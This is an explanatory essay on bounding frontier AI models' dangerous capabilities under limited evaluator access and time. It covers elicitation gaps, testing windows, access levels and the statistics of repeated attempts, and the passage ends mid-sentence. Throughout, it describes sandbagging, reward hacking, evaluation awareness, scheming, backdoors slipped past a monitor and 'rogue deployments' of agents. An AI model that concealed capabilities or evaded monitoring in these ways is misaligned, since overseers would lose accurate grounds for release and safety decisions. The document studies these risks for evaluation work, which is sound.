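# Bounding Unobserved Capabilities in AI Model Evaluations with Limited Access and Time

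## What a capability test shows and what it leaves open

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or correcting the instructions for a laboratory experiment, and count how many it completes. AI companies, government institutes and independent organisations test new models before release. They test most carefully for skills that could do great harm: breaking into computer systems, helping to make biological weapons, and working for long stretches without supervision. The results influence whether a company releases a model and what safeguards it adds.

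A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried, which is roughly how *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines the word. Capability is distinct from propensity, which is what the model tends to do. A model may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon and still refuse every request to do so. Both can be tested. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, measures what models would do if given dangerous tools, and found little relationship between general capability and safe behaviour under pressure.

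Abilities and propensities call for different mathematics. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model of psychological testing, in which the chance that a test taker completes a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is how sharply success gives way to failure as tasks get harder, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success, but more of a propensity, such as willingness to take risks, can. Offered $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, a very cautious AI model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, and both miss the $30 gamble, which has the best average return. The paper therefore gives a propensity a range of good values, with the chance of success falling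 on either side. The standard ability model, however, can only treat a failure as evidence of lower ability, so an AI model that refused the task or chose to fail it ends up with a lower estimated θ, just as an incompetent one does.

### From a score to a claim of safety

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a developer has written 50 tasks that represent the work of breaking into a company's network, and its policy sets the threshold at 50%. A new model completes 10 of the tasks, or 20%.

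The developer would now like to make an inability argument, which is that the model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, state it as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), explain it with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, because he does not steal, or because the head of a security service vouches for its safety. The inability argument corresponds to a fourth case, in which no jail is needed because the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk.

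For some years, companies relied on arguments of this kind, often without stating them. In Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described companies as reasoning that a model can hardly help build a bioweapon if it does badly on a biology quiz. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year" because models would by then be able to do the dangerous things.

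The argument has a weakness even while models score low. The 10 tasks that the model completed establish what Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. No later finding can overturn that result, provided the model did not succeed by exploiting a flaw in the test (reward hacking). It is less certain what the result implies outside the test, because a score predicts performance on more tasks from the same set, and real intruders do not pick their targets from such a set.

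The 40 failures establish much less. Each could mean that the model cannot do the task, or that it would have succeeded with a clearer prompt or a second try. To conclude that the model cannot do the tasks, the developer has to add assumptions, which Clymer and colleagues list. A model that fails the tasks must also be unable to carry out the real attack. The model must still fail after evaluators fine-tune it (train it further on worked examples of the tasks), and fine-tuning must reliably bring out the skill. The people who devised the tasks must be roughly as good at thinking up ways to do harm as the likely attackers and the model itself. Finally, the model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even though it may learn during use and, if its weights are public, anyone may retrain it. Without these assumptions, 20% is only a lower bound on the share of tasks the model can do.

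METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and the smaller o1-mini on tasks in autonomous work and AI research. Neither did better than the best public model METR had already tested, yet METR added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". This was an early public admission of the limits of such tests from an organisation that specialises in them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar limit across the whole field, where tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

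### Four gaps

The best that the model in the invented case could do may lie above 20% for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

If each task got a single attempt, 10 out of 50 would be the expected score for a model that always completes 8 of the tasks and has a one-in-ten chance at each of 20 others. With 20 attempts at every task, the same model with the same tools has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of at least one success on each of the 20 uncertain tasks. On average it then completes between 25 and 26 tasks, or 51%, which is over the threshold. The 51% figure is the relevant one for an intruder who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked. The sampling gap is the capability that evaluators miss by making too few attempts.

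The tasks may be at fault. If ten of the 50 are broken, say because a required file is missing, the model really completed 10 out of 40. A worse case is a suite that leaves out the kind of work the model is good at. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that has also learned from genomic data and spots biological threats that no human evaluator thought to test for. This is the coverage gap. It also includes tasks that are too easy, since a model that completes nearly all of them could be slightly or vastly more capable than its score indicates.

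Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance, through prompting, tools, more computation or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the model showed under test and what it would show with better elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of security tasks, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of memory errors called buffer overflows. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and a loop in which to act. The model then exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The rise from 71% to 100% is a sampling gap on top of the elicitation gap. A jump this large may be due as much to a poor first set-up as to the model, and Barnett and Thiergart note that scores on other benchmarks have risen more steadily.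 But the invented model needs only 30 more points to reach its threshold, less than half of the 66 points GPT-4 Turbo gained from the scaffold alone.

The remaining possibility is that the model deliberately underperformed on the evaluation, which is called sandbagging. Researchers have already fine-tuned models to imitate the scores of weaker ones, so the possibility is more than theoretical. The capability that evaluators miss because of sandbagging is the concealment gap. Goemans and colleagues make the same distinction in their template, separating sandbagging from "prosaic underelicitation", where the evaluators did not try hard enough. They assume without evidence that these two cover every way of under-eliciting a model.

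Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, explains mathematically why concealment is so hard to rule out. Mahran groups together the inputs that an agent cannot tell apart. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws, or more, can work out which inputs look alike to the evaluator and answer as though it could not tell them apart either. A model that misses some of the evaluator's distinctions cannot fake them, because it must give the same answer to inputs that look identical to it, and an evaluator who sees the difference will catch the mistake. Testing can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound, and no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model.

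The proofs concern an idealised agent that carries no memory from one question to the next, knows how its evaluator perceives things and can compute whatever pretence it needs. Real models may well be less skilled at pretending. The proofs also concern the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient. The result still applies to the invented case in a modest form. If the pretence is good enough, an evaluator cannot tell from the answers alone whether a model can only reach 20% or has chosen to score 20%.

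How far evaluators can close any of these gaps depends mostly on time and access. More attempts take time and computing power. New tasks are slow and expensive to develop. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR staff member, estimates that having two human experts work through each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, just to measure how long people need, would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. Elicitation takes repeated rounds of improvement and often requires permission to fine-tune the model or to use a version without safety training. Asking more of the same questions does little against concealment. Evaluators need something besides the answers, such as the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers), the activity inside the network or the right to retrain it. All of this has to fit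 into the testing window, the period in which evaluators can test a given version of a model before a decision or report is due.

### Evaluation as an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* starts from the opposite end and treats the ceiling as the very thing an evaluation should produce. On its definition, a capability evaluation yields a number that caps the score which particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Getting that number takes four steps, which in the invented case would go like this:

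1. Specify a risk metric. The developer decides what harm to count, say the number of company networks that people break into with the model's help in a year.
2. Construct a proxy task. Nobody can turn the model loose on real companies, so the 50 tasks stand in for them.
3. Elicit capabilities. Evaluators prompt, equip and train the model until they have grounds to believe that it could do no better on these tasks or on similar ones.
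4. Extrapolate. From the result on the tasks, the developer estimates an upper limit on the number of break-ins.

Redwood's own example is an experiment on backdoors, hidden openings that a model might insert into a company's code. The researchers wrote programming problems in which an untrusted model tried to get backdoors past a monitoring system. They had a red team (people who play the attacker) prompt the model with promising attacks, then conservatively estimated how many backdoors would get through in real use.

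Extrapolation requires some comparison with human performance. Goemans and colleagues propose having people of known skill attempt the tasks. If a cybersecurity apprentice using only internet search completes half of them, then a beginner who completes half with the model's help is working at an apprentice's level, and 50% is a sensible threshold. They admit that study volunteers may lack the drive of real attackers, so the comparison is only rough.

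Redwood says elicitation serves two purposes that evaluators easily confuse. One is "human-bounding" elicitation, which estimates the most that people could get out of the model by prompting it, equipping it with tools or training it further. A red team stands in for those people, and judging the result is fairly simple because evaluators only have to compare the two groups' labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model, but less so than the entire machine-learning research community, which will keep inventing better methods. Redwood therefore proposes keeping the model's weights secure and repeating the evaluation as methods improve.

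"Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model itself might do differently in use if something in its real inputs unlocks behaviour that the test did not. For this, the developer needs a stand-in that behaves as badly, and as competently, as the real model plausibly could. Sandbagging is one reason the model might behave differently in use, but Redwood also lists more ordinary ones. The model may have a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, or may imitate how a human would do a task when it has a better way of its own.

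In the invented case, 20% could be a fair cap on what amateur criminals would achieve with the model without capping what the model would do by itself. This distinction also narrows Redwood's dispute with Barnett and Thiergart, who flatly deny that evaluations can establish upper bounds. They accept that evaluators could, in principle, assess misuse by eliciting more from the model than attackers can, since attackers can only use what they manage to elicit. A misaligned system acting on its own doesn't have that limit. But they deny that anyone can tell when elicitation has reached a model's full potential. Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", which leaves room for evidence in either direction. The two positions are close on misuse by weak attackers, where Redwood's seems more useful. Much of Barnett and Thiergart's objection still holds for autonomous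 models, because there are no attackers whose labour and skill evaluators could compare with their own.

### Guarantees and probabilities

A capability bound is an upper limit on what a model can do, stated with its assumptions and level of confidence. The strongest bound would guarantee that the invented model will never pass 50%, whatever elicitation technique is used. That would require a scientific understanding of how networks produce their abilities, which nobody has. If Mahran is right, no amount of behavioural testing can replace that understanding unless one assumes that the model cooperates.

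A probabilistic bound is a more realistic aim. The developer estimates a range for what a given kind of actor could get the model to do with a given amount of effort and time, then compares the top of the range with the threshold. Part of the range reflects sampling error. If the 50 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 10 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 34% on the pool, which is well under 50%. But that interval covers only sampling error. It assumes the same prompts, tools and number of attempts, and that the model tried.

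To widen the range around a score honestly, evaluators would need data on how much scores tend to rise with ten or a hundred times as much spending on elicitation, and how far off earlier projections of this kind were. Collecting some of this data looks feasible. But without a theory of how scores rise with effort, the final percentage still seems to be expert opinion, likely to be least reliable when a new technique breaks the trend. A developer can act sensibly on a calibrated guess, for instance by applying the threshold to the top of the range instead of the score, but should not describe the guess as proof.

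Even the statistical uncertainty can be too large for a result to be useful. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was 12 hours, with a 95% upper limit of 60 hours. The upper limit was so high because the model already completed more than 80% of METR's tasks, and too few hard ones remained to show where it would fail.

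## How much access and time evaluators get

The company that built a model decides what outside evaluators may do with it and for how long. Most get black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two deeper levels. Grey-box access lets evaluators see some of what happens inside the network, or fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the network, so they can inspect and alter its internal activity and choose the fine-tuning objective. Companies can limit access, time and background information separately, for example by giving evaluators deep access but little time.

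### What each kind of access is good for

More time helps with the sampling, coverage and elicitation gaps, but by itself does little about concealment. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less mostly rely on public benchmarks and prompts they already have. They usually lack the time to write new tasks, build a scaffold that suits the model or re-run tests that failed.

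A computing budget mainly lets evaluators make more attempts, which narrows the sampling gap. It also allows longer runs, which can raise a model's performance and so count as elicitation. Evaluators who must wait for the public version may hit rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send, and end up with too few attempts for a statistically meaningful result. Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rates each possible next piece of text, can replace some of this computing power. If a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a 3% chance, an evaluator with log-probabilities can read that figure directly, whereas one counting answers would need about 33 attempts on average to see the right answer once. Log-probabilities are less useful for a task that takes an agent thousands of steps, because no single probability in the output represents the chance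 of success.

Evaluation results describe the checkpoint that was tested. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, asks for snapshots as close as possible to the version the company will release. An early checkpoint lacks whatever later training added. Strictly speaking, this problem falls outside the four gaps, because the evaluators have measured a different model from the one released. Access to several checkpoints from the same training run could help evaluators detect concealment. If a model's score on dangerous tasks drops from one checkpoint to the next while its other scores rise, evaluators have a reason to look for sandbagging, although ordinary safety training can produce the same pattern.

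SecureBio also requests versions without safety filters or safety training. Refusals can hide a capability, so removing them closes part of the elicitation gap and shows more accurately what attackers could get by bypassing the safeguards. Permission to fine-tune can reveal more, because training can bring out skills that prompting misses. It may also help uncover capabilities that a model is concealing, since the training rewards success whether the model was failing from inability or by choice. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for models that users can fine-tune themselves, including open-weight models.

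Visible chain of thought is most useful for detecting concealment. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of reward hacking. Reasoning text can also expose a broken task or a misread instruction, which helps with coverage and elicitation. Evaluators with white-box access can look for signs of deception in the network's internal activity, so they depend less on what the model writes.

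Companies can help evaluators by sharing background information. A breakdown of the training data shows which dangerous subjects the model may have learned, so evaluators can write tasks on them and narrow the coverage gap. Details of the company's own scaffold narrow the elicitation gap. Internal test results give evaluators something to compare their scores with, even if the company shares very little. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR only that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and the review of the model's reasoning were not misleading, although METR had to take the answers largely on trust.

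The right to publish lets evaluators show others how large the gaps in their testing were, though it doesn't close them. SecureBio writes its own public reports and includes which versions it tested and for how long. Developers see the reports in advance and may point out confidential business information, but SecureBio does not let them remove unfavourable results.

### Testing windows from 2023 to 2026

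In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also described a cut from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds.

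Testing windows have shrunk partly because new models now come out much faster. METR lists evaluations in partnership with OpenAI in February, April, August and November of 2025. With six months of testing for each release, OpenAI would often have had two or three models under test at once. This pace would make the six-month window hard to restore, but it hardly justifies a window of a few days.

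Later figures suggest that outside evaluators commonly get about a week. Charnock and colleagues report a week for two Anthropic models of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) were among the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, citing SecureBio's disclosure, reports that OpenAI agreed in 2026 to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately got four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

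METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a longer window, but the window was for an assessment of four companies that was not tied to any release.

| Year | Model | Evaluators | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI's safety testers | Six months | City AM, relaying the Financial Times |
| 2025 | New OpenAI models | Some safety testers | Days, sometimes less than a week | City AM, relaying the Financial Times |
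| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | External evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | "1 week" in one passage, "less than a week" in another | Charnock and colleagues |
| 2026 | Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR | Four-week assessment window | METR |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Five business days agreed, four received | NPR |
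| 2026 | New models in general | Outside evaluators | Often 10 to 14 days' notice | NPR |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some measure notice of a release and others measure days with the model. The Financial Times figures also come from people involved in the testing, while SecureBio's come from a formal disclosure. Some evaluations run longer, such as METR's two weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the work is rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

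### What a late change of checkpoint costs

A hypothetical evaluation has 100 tasks, with 5 attempts at each and 4 hours per attempt, so it needs 100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 hours of running time. If the computing budget allows 50 attempts to run in parallel, the evaluation takes 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 hours to finish.

Two full rounds of runs fit into a working week if nothing crashes. Suppose access begins at 9 a.m. on Monday and the results are due at 5 p.m. on Friday. The evaluators spend Monday connecting the model to their software and start the first round at 5 p.m. It finishes at 9 a.m. on Wednesday. They spend Wednesday reading transcripts, repairing broken tasks and improving the scaffold, then start the second round at 5 p.m. It finishes at 9 a.m. on Friday, which leaves eight hours for analysis and writing.

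At 9 a.m. on Thursday, 16 hours into the second round, the developer replaces the checkpoint. The 200 attempts finished so far came from a model that the company will not release. If the evaluators keep Friday for analysis, they have 24 hours to test the new checkpoint, enough for six batches of 50, or 300 attempts instead of the planned 500.

The evaluators could make three attempts at every task instead of five. The chance of catching a skill that works one time in ten would then fall from 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, which widens the sampling gap. They could also make five attempts at 60 of the tasks and drop the other 40, which widens the coverage gap. If the developer raised the limit to 84 parallel runs, all 500 attempts would fit into the 24 hours. But extra computing power cannot make an evaluation shorter than its longest single attempt, so a task that takes an agent 30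 hours still would not fit. Extra computing power also would not restore the lost round of elicitation. The new checkpoint gets one round, with a scaffold that the evaluators adjusted to the previous checkpoint.

Evaluators can save time by running a small sample of tasks on both checkpoints and applying the old results to the new checkpoint if the scores match. The bound then also depends on the extra training having changed nothing that the sample missed. France's evaluation institute INESIA, in advice summarised by UK AISI, recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which results matter to a decision. Here, that probably means keeping the tasks that could raise the score above the capability threshold.

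A longer window makes a change to the model less damaging but more likely. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, so evaluators who start early risk testing something very different from the released version. The developer can avoid this by freezing the model before the window opens, but this delays the release.

### METR's assessment of four companies

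METR did not tie the assessment for its Frontier Risk Report to the release schedule. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, and the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with public evidence and its own tests, which included eight open-ended challenges. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure.

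METR then wrote a private report for each company, and then a public report. Each company approved which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose, and could redact or anonymise any of them. METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made small edits after their comments. The companies had no right to approve the report itself, whereas under earlier arrangements METR had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

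A company could silently withdraw from the procedure at any point before it approved any of its non-public information for the report, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began the process and withdrew. METR acknowledges this, and also that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Its statement about redactions therefore depends on METR's judgement of what mattered.

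A pre-release test covers a single model. The developer chooses when it happens, usually after staff have begun using the model internally. METR has long objected to relying on such tests, and a January 2025 post in its *Updates* argues that models can be dangerous before public deployment. The pilot covered models in internal use whether or not anyone planned to release them, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically. UK AISI has also described testing at intervals, for instance when a model passes the previous best scores during training, when a developer adds new tools, or when outside research gives users better ways to elicit capabilities. Any of these could outdate an earlier bound.

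METR judged that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. This limit on robustness is an upper bound on risk, and it depends on the companies' security and monitoring as well as on what the models can do. In *Progress Report March* (2026), an update for its supporters, METR credits the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access with letting it bound risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". The claim is plausible, but the bound holds only for the models and safeguards of early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

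METR tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026, and its website now lists a second risk assessment exercise, dated August to October 2026. In October it also put forward a proposal for informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI systems, in which developers would work with METR to produce and share the evidence. The proposal has three parts:

- **Alignment:** how to analyse a developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.
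- **Control:** whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught.
- **AI research:** how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

The question about training matters for concealment because training may remove the visible signs of bad behaviour without removing the behaviour. An outsider can hardly investigate this without knowing how the developer trained the model.

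### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Much of the argument for such access comes from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can recognise tests and deceive could appear harmless in every test and behave differently in use. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that external evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. Apollo adds that an independent party can examine sensitive internals and publish only its conclusion, which makes a company's claims more credible without exposing its secrets. Apollo also expects that detecting scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own goals, takes skills that one outside team could build up and use at several companies. These would be different from knowledge of a developer's own training runs, which its staff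 understand far better than any outsider could.

Some developers have tried such arrangements. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR's list of updates also has an entry, dated 22 October 2026, on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR and one Redwood Research employee. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They support Apollo's case only indirectly, because they tested monitoring rather than model capabilities, but outsiders who could only send prompts to a model would have had little chance of finding the same flaws.

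In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced what NPR calls the field's first embedded third-party evaluation partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged this possible conflict of interest. Non-profit evaluators also have ties to AI companies. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that it uses their products without paying for all the computing power, shares a research centre with some of their staff, and has people with close personal relationships at the companies. Embedded evaluators will probably find it even harder to be independent, because they see the same colleagues every day and need the company's goodwill to stay.

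Deeper access also creates security risks. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and a leak of fine-tuning data or of methods for getting past safeguards would help attackers. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator who works with several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

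Evaluators also need to keep their held-out test questions private, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out. SecureBio, for example, never shares one set of its tasks with anyone and compares models' scores on it with their scores on the rest. When it runs tasks for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary figures. An evaluator working on the developer's computers would need some technical guarantee that its tasks and solutions stay private.

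Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the security and staffing problems. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators work through a controlled interface, give them accounts that expire, and appoint one person to coordinate the work. That seems right for problems that engineering and money can reduce. However, setting up these safeguards takes time from the staff preparing the release, and the safeguards do much less to protect evaluators' independence.

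Even an independent evaluator with complete access may learn little. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, makes this point in its title and raises the question of how to make the results of such access useful. Evaluators can't use a recording of a network's internal activity to detect sandbagging until someone has a method for interpreting it and has checked that method on models known to sandbag. Four days with full access may produce a worse bound than four weeks with black-box access if the evaluators spend the four days getting their tools to run. Apollo is probably right that deeper access is necessary for evaluating a model that recognises tests, but whether it is sufficient depends on methods that are still immature.

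### Rules on time and access

Few of the promises companies have made about outside evaluation mention how much time evaluators get. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR, no law yet requires third-party evaluations or specifies how extensive they must be.

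The most detailed official terms are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The provisions on testing time, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply to the most advanced models. Evaluation teams are to have "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse the model evaluations", as appropriate for the risk and for the method and its novelty. The Code gives the example of "a period of at least 20 business days", which it calls "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". This is not a fixed minimum, although Charnock and colleagues describe it as a requirement. A developer that allowed ten days could still argue that ten were enough for a particular risk and method, though it would be departing from the Code's norm.

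The Code also covers most of the other dimensions of access. Where appropriate, evaluators are to get the network's internal activity, chains of thought and the model versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". They are also to get relevant training data, past evaluation results and enough computing budget for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs. The Code lists fine-tuning as an elicitation technique. Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission, which gives private test questions some protection. The appendices on evaluation teams and external evaluators do not mention a right to publish.

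Two exceptions weaken the Code's commitment to external evaluation. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment. It can also skip them if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

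Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make the Code's word "adequate" more concrete. Black-box access with minimal information would be enough for minor updates, grey-box access with substantial information for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for step changes or for releases that depend on the evaluation results. A release justified by an inability argument depends on those results, so under this scheme evaluators would need white-box access and comprehensive information, which is far more than most outside evaluators now get.

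Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, through the industry group AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations and states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio helped write the standard and follows it, but had four days with GPT-6 Astra. Under its own rules, SecureBio discloses the shortfall and its likely effect on the risk judgement, but it cannot make a developer wait.

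## What a limited number of attempts can rule out

Suppose evaluators ask a model to break into a test server 30 times and it fails every time. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. When p is 1%, this is 74%, so the 30 failures are weak evidence against the model having a 1% success rate.

To get an upper limit, evaluators can ask how large p could be before 30 straight failures became surprising. By the usual convention, a result is surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit after n straight failures:

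p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is close to 3/n. After 30 failures and no successes, the exact limit is 9.5%, and 3/n gives 10%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is: if the true rate is above the limit, a run with no successes happens less than one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model's rate is below 9.5%, which also depends on what the evaluators knew beforehand.

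An attacker who succeeds on 9.5% of tries is almost certain to succeed at least once in 100 tries.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Shortcut 3/n | Chance of a success within 100 tries at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 26% |
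| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A bound below 1% therefore takes 299 failures in a row, and the patient attacker could still have better than even odds. To show at 95% confidence that someone with K tries has less than an even chance of succeeding at least once, evaluators need about 4.3 × K straight failures. To show that the chance is below 5%, they need about 58 × K, or roughly 5,840 failures for 100 tries. At four hours per attempt and 50 attempts in parallel, as in the previous section's hypothetical evaluation, a single task would take almost 20 days of continuous running.

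Like any sampling interval, the limit assumes the same set-up, including the computation per attempt, and a model that tries.

### More tasks or more repeats

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same few tasks rarely are. Suppose a model fails 300 times, with 30 attempts at each of 10 tasks. Putting n = 300 into the formula gives a limit just under 1%. But the tasks may come from a pool in which the model always completes some tasks and never completes the rest. All 30 attempts at a task then have the same result, so the evaluators have only 10 independent observations. The limit on the share of tasks in the pool that the model can do is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

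Most models fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a rough correction, dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (r − 1)ρ, where r is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With 30 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 19 independent ones.

Repeats are still the right choice when the concern is one particular task. If a developer wants to know whether a model can break into one specific system, each of 30 attempts at that system is a useful observation. Evaluators need to test more systems to learn whether the model can break into systems in general.

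With a fixed budget, each repeat takes the place of a new task. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide the budget, using recorded results for 16 model configurations on 880 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, with five runs per task. For each configuration, they treated the average over all 4,400 runs as the true score and estimated it from only 1,100 runs. One plan used one run of every task and a second run of 220 randomly chosen tasks. The other used 1,100 runs chosen at random from the 4,400. The first plan gave narrower 95% confidence intervals for 15 of the 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

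Repeating tasks helps because an evaluator who runs each task only once can't tell whether the score is exact. Suppose 40% of the single runs succeed. The model may complete the same 40% of tasks every time, in which case the score is exact, or it may have a 40% chance of completing each task on any run, in which case luck affected the score. One run per task gives much the same results in both cases, so a valid interval has to be wide enough for both. A second run helps distinguish them, because two runs of the same task always agree in the first case and often disagree in the second. Cheng and colleagues prove that with M tasks and one run of each, the interval's width can shrink no faster than 1/√M. If the evaluator repeats a fixed share of the tasks and the runs agree, the width shrinks like 1/M.

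Raising the number of repeats from 220 to 440 or 880 barely increased the method's lead over random picking at the same budget. Skipping some tasks to allow more repeats gave wider intervals than random picking in all 16 configurations. On recordings of AI agents with up to two episodes per run, the method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

For short tasks with stable outcomes, the results support running every task once and repeating about a quarter of them. They offer little guidance on long agent tasks, which matter most for hacking and autonomous work. Even a precise average doesn't set an upper limit on what a persistent attacker could achieve, and the paper warns against reading its efficiency gains as safety guarantees.

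### Predicting many attempts from few

For an attacker who can retry, the relevant score is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model completes at least once in k attempts. If evaluators have made n attempts at a task, with c successes, and n is at least k, they can estimate pass@k for that task directly:

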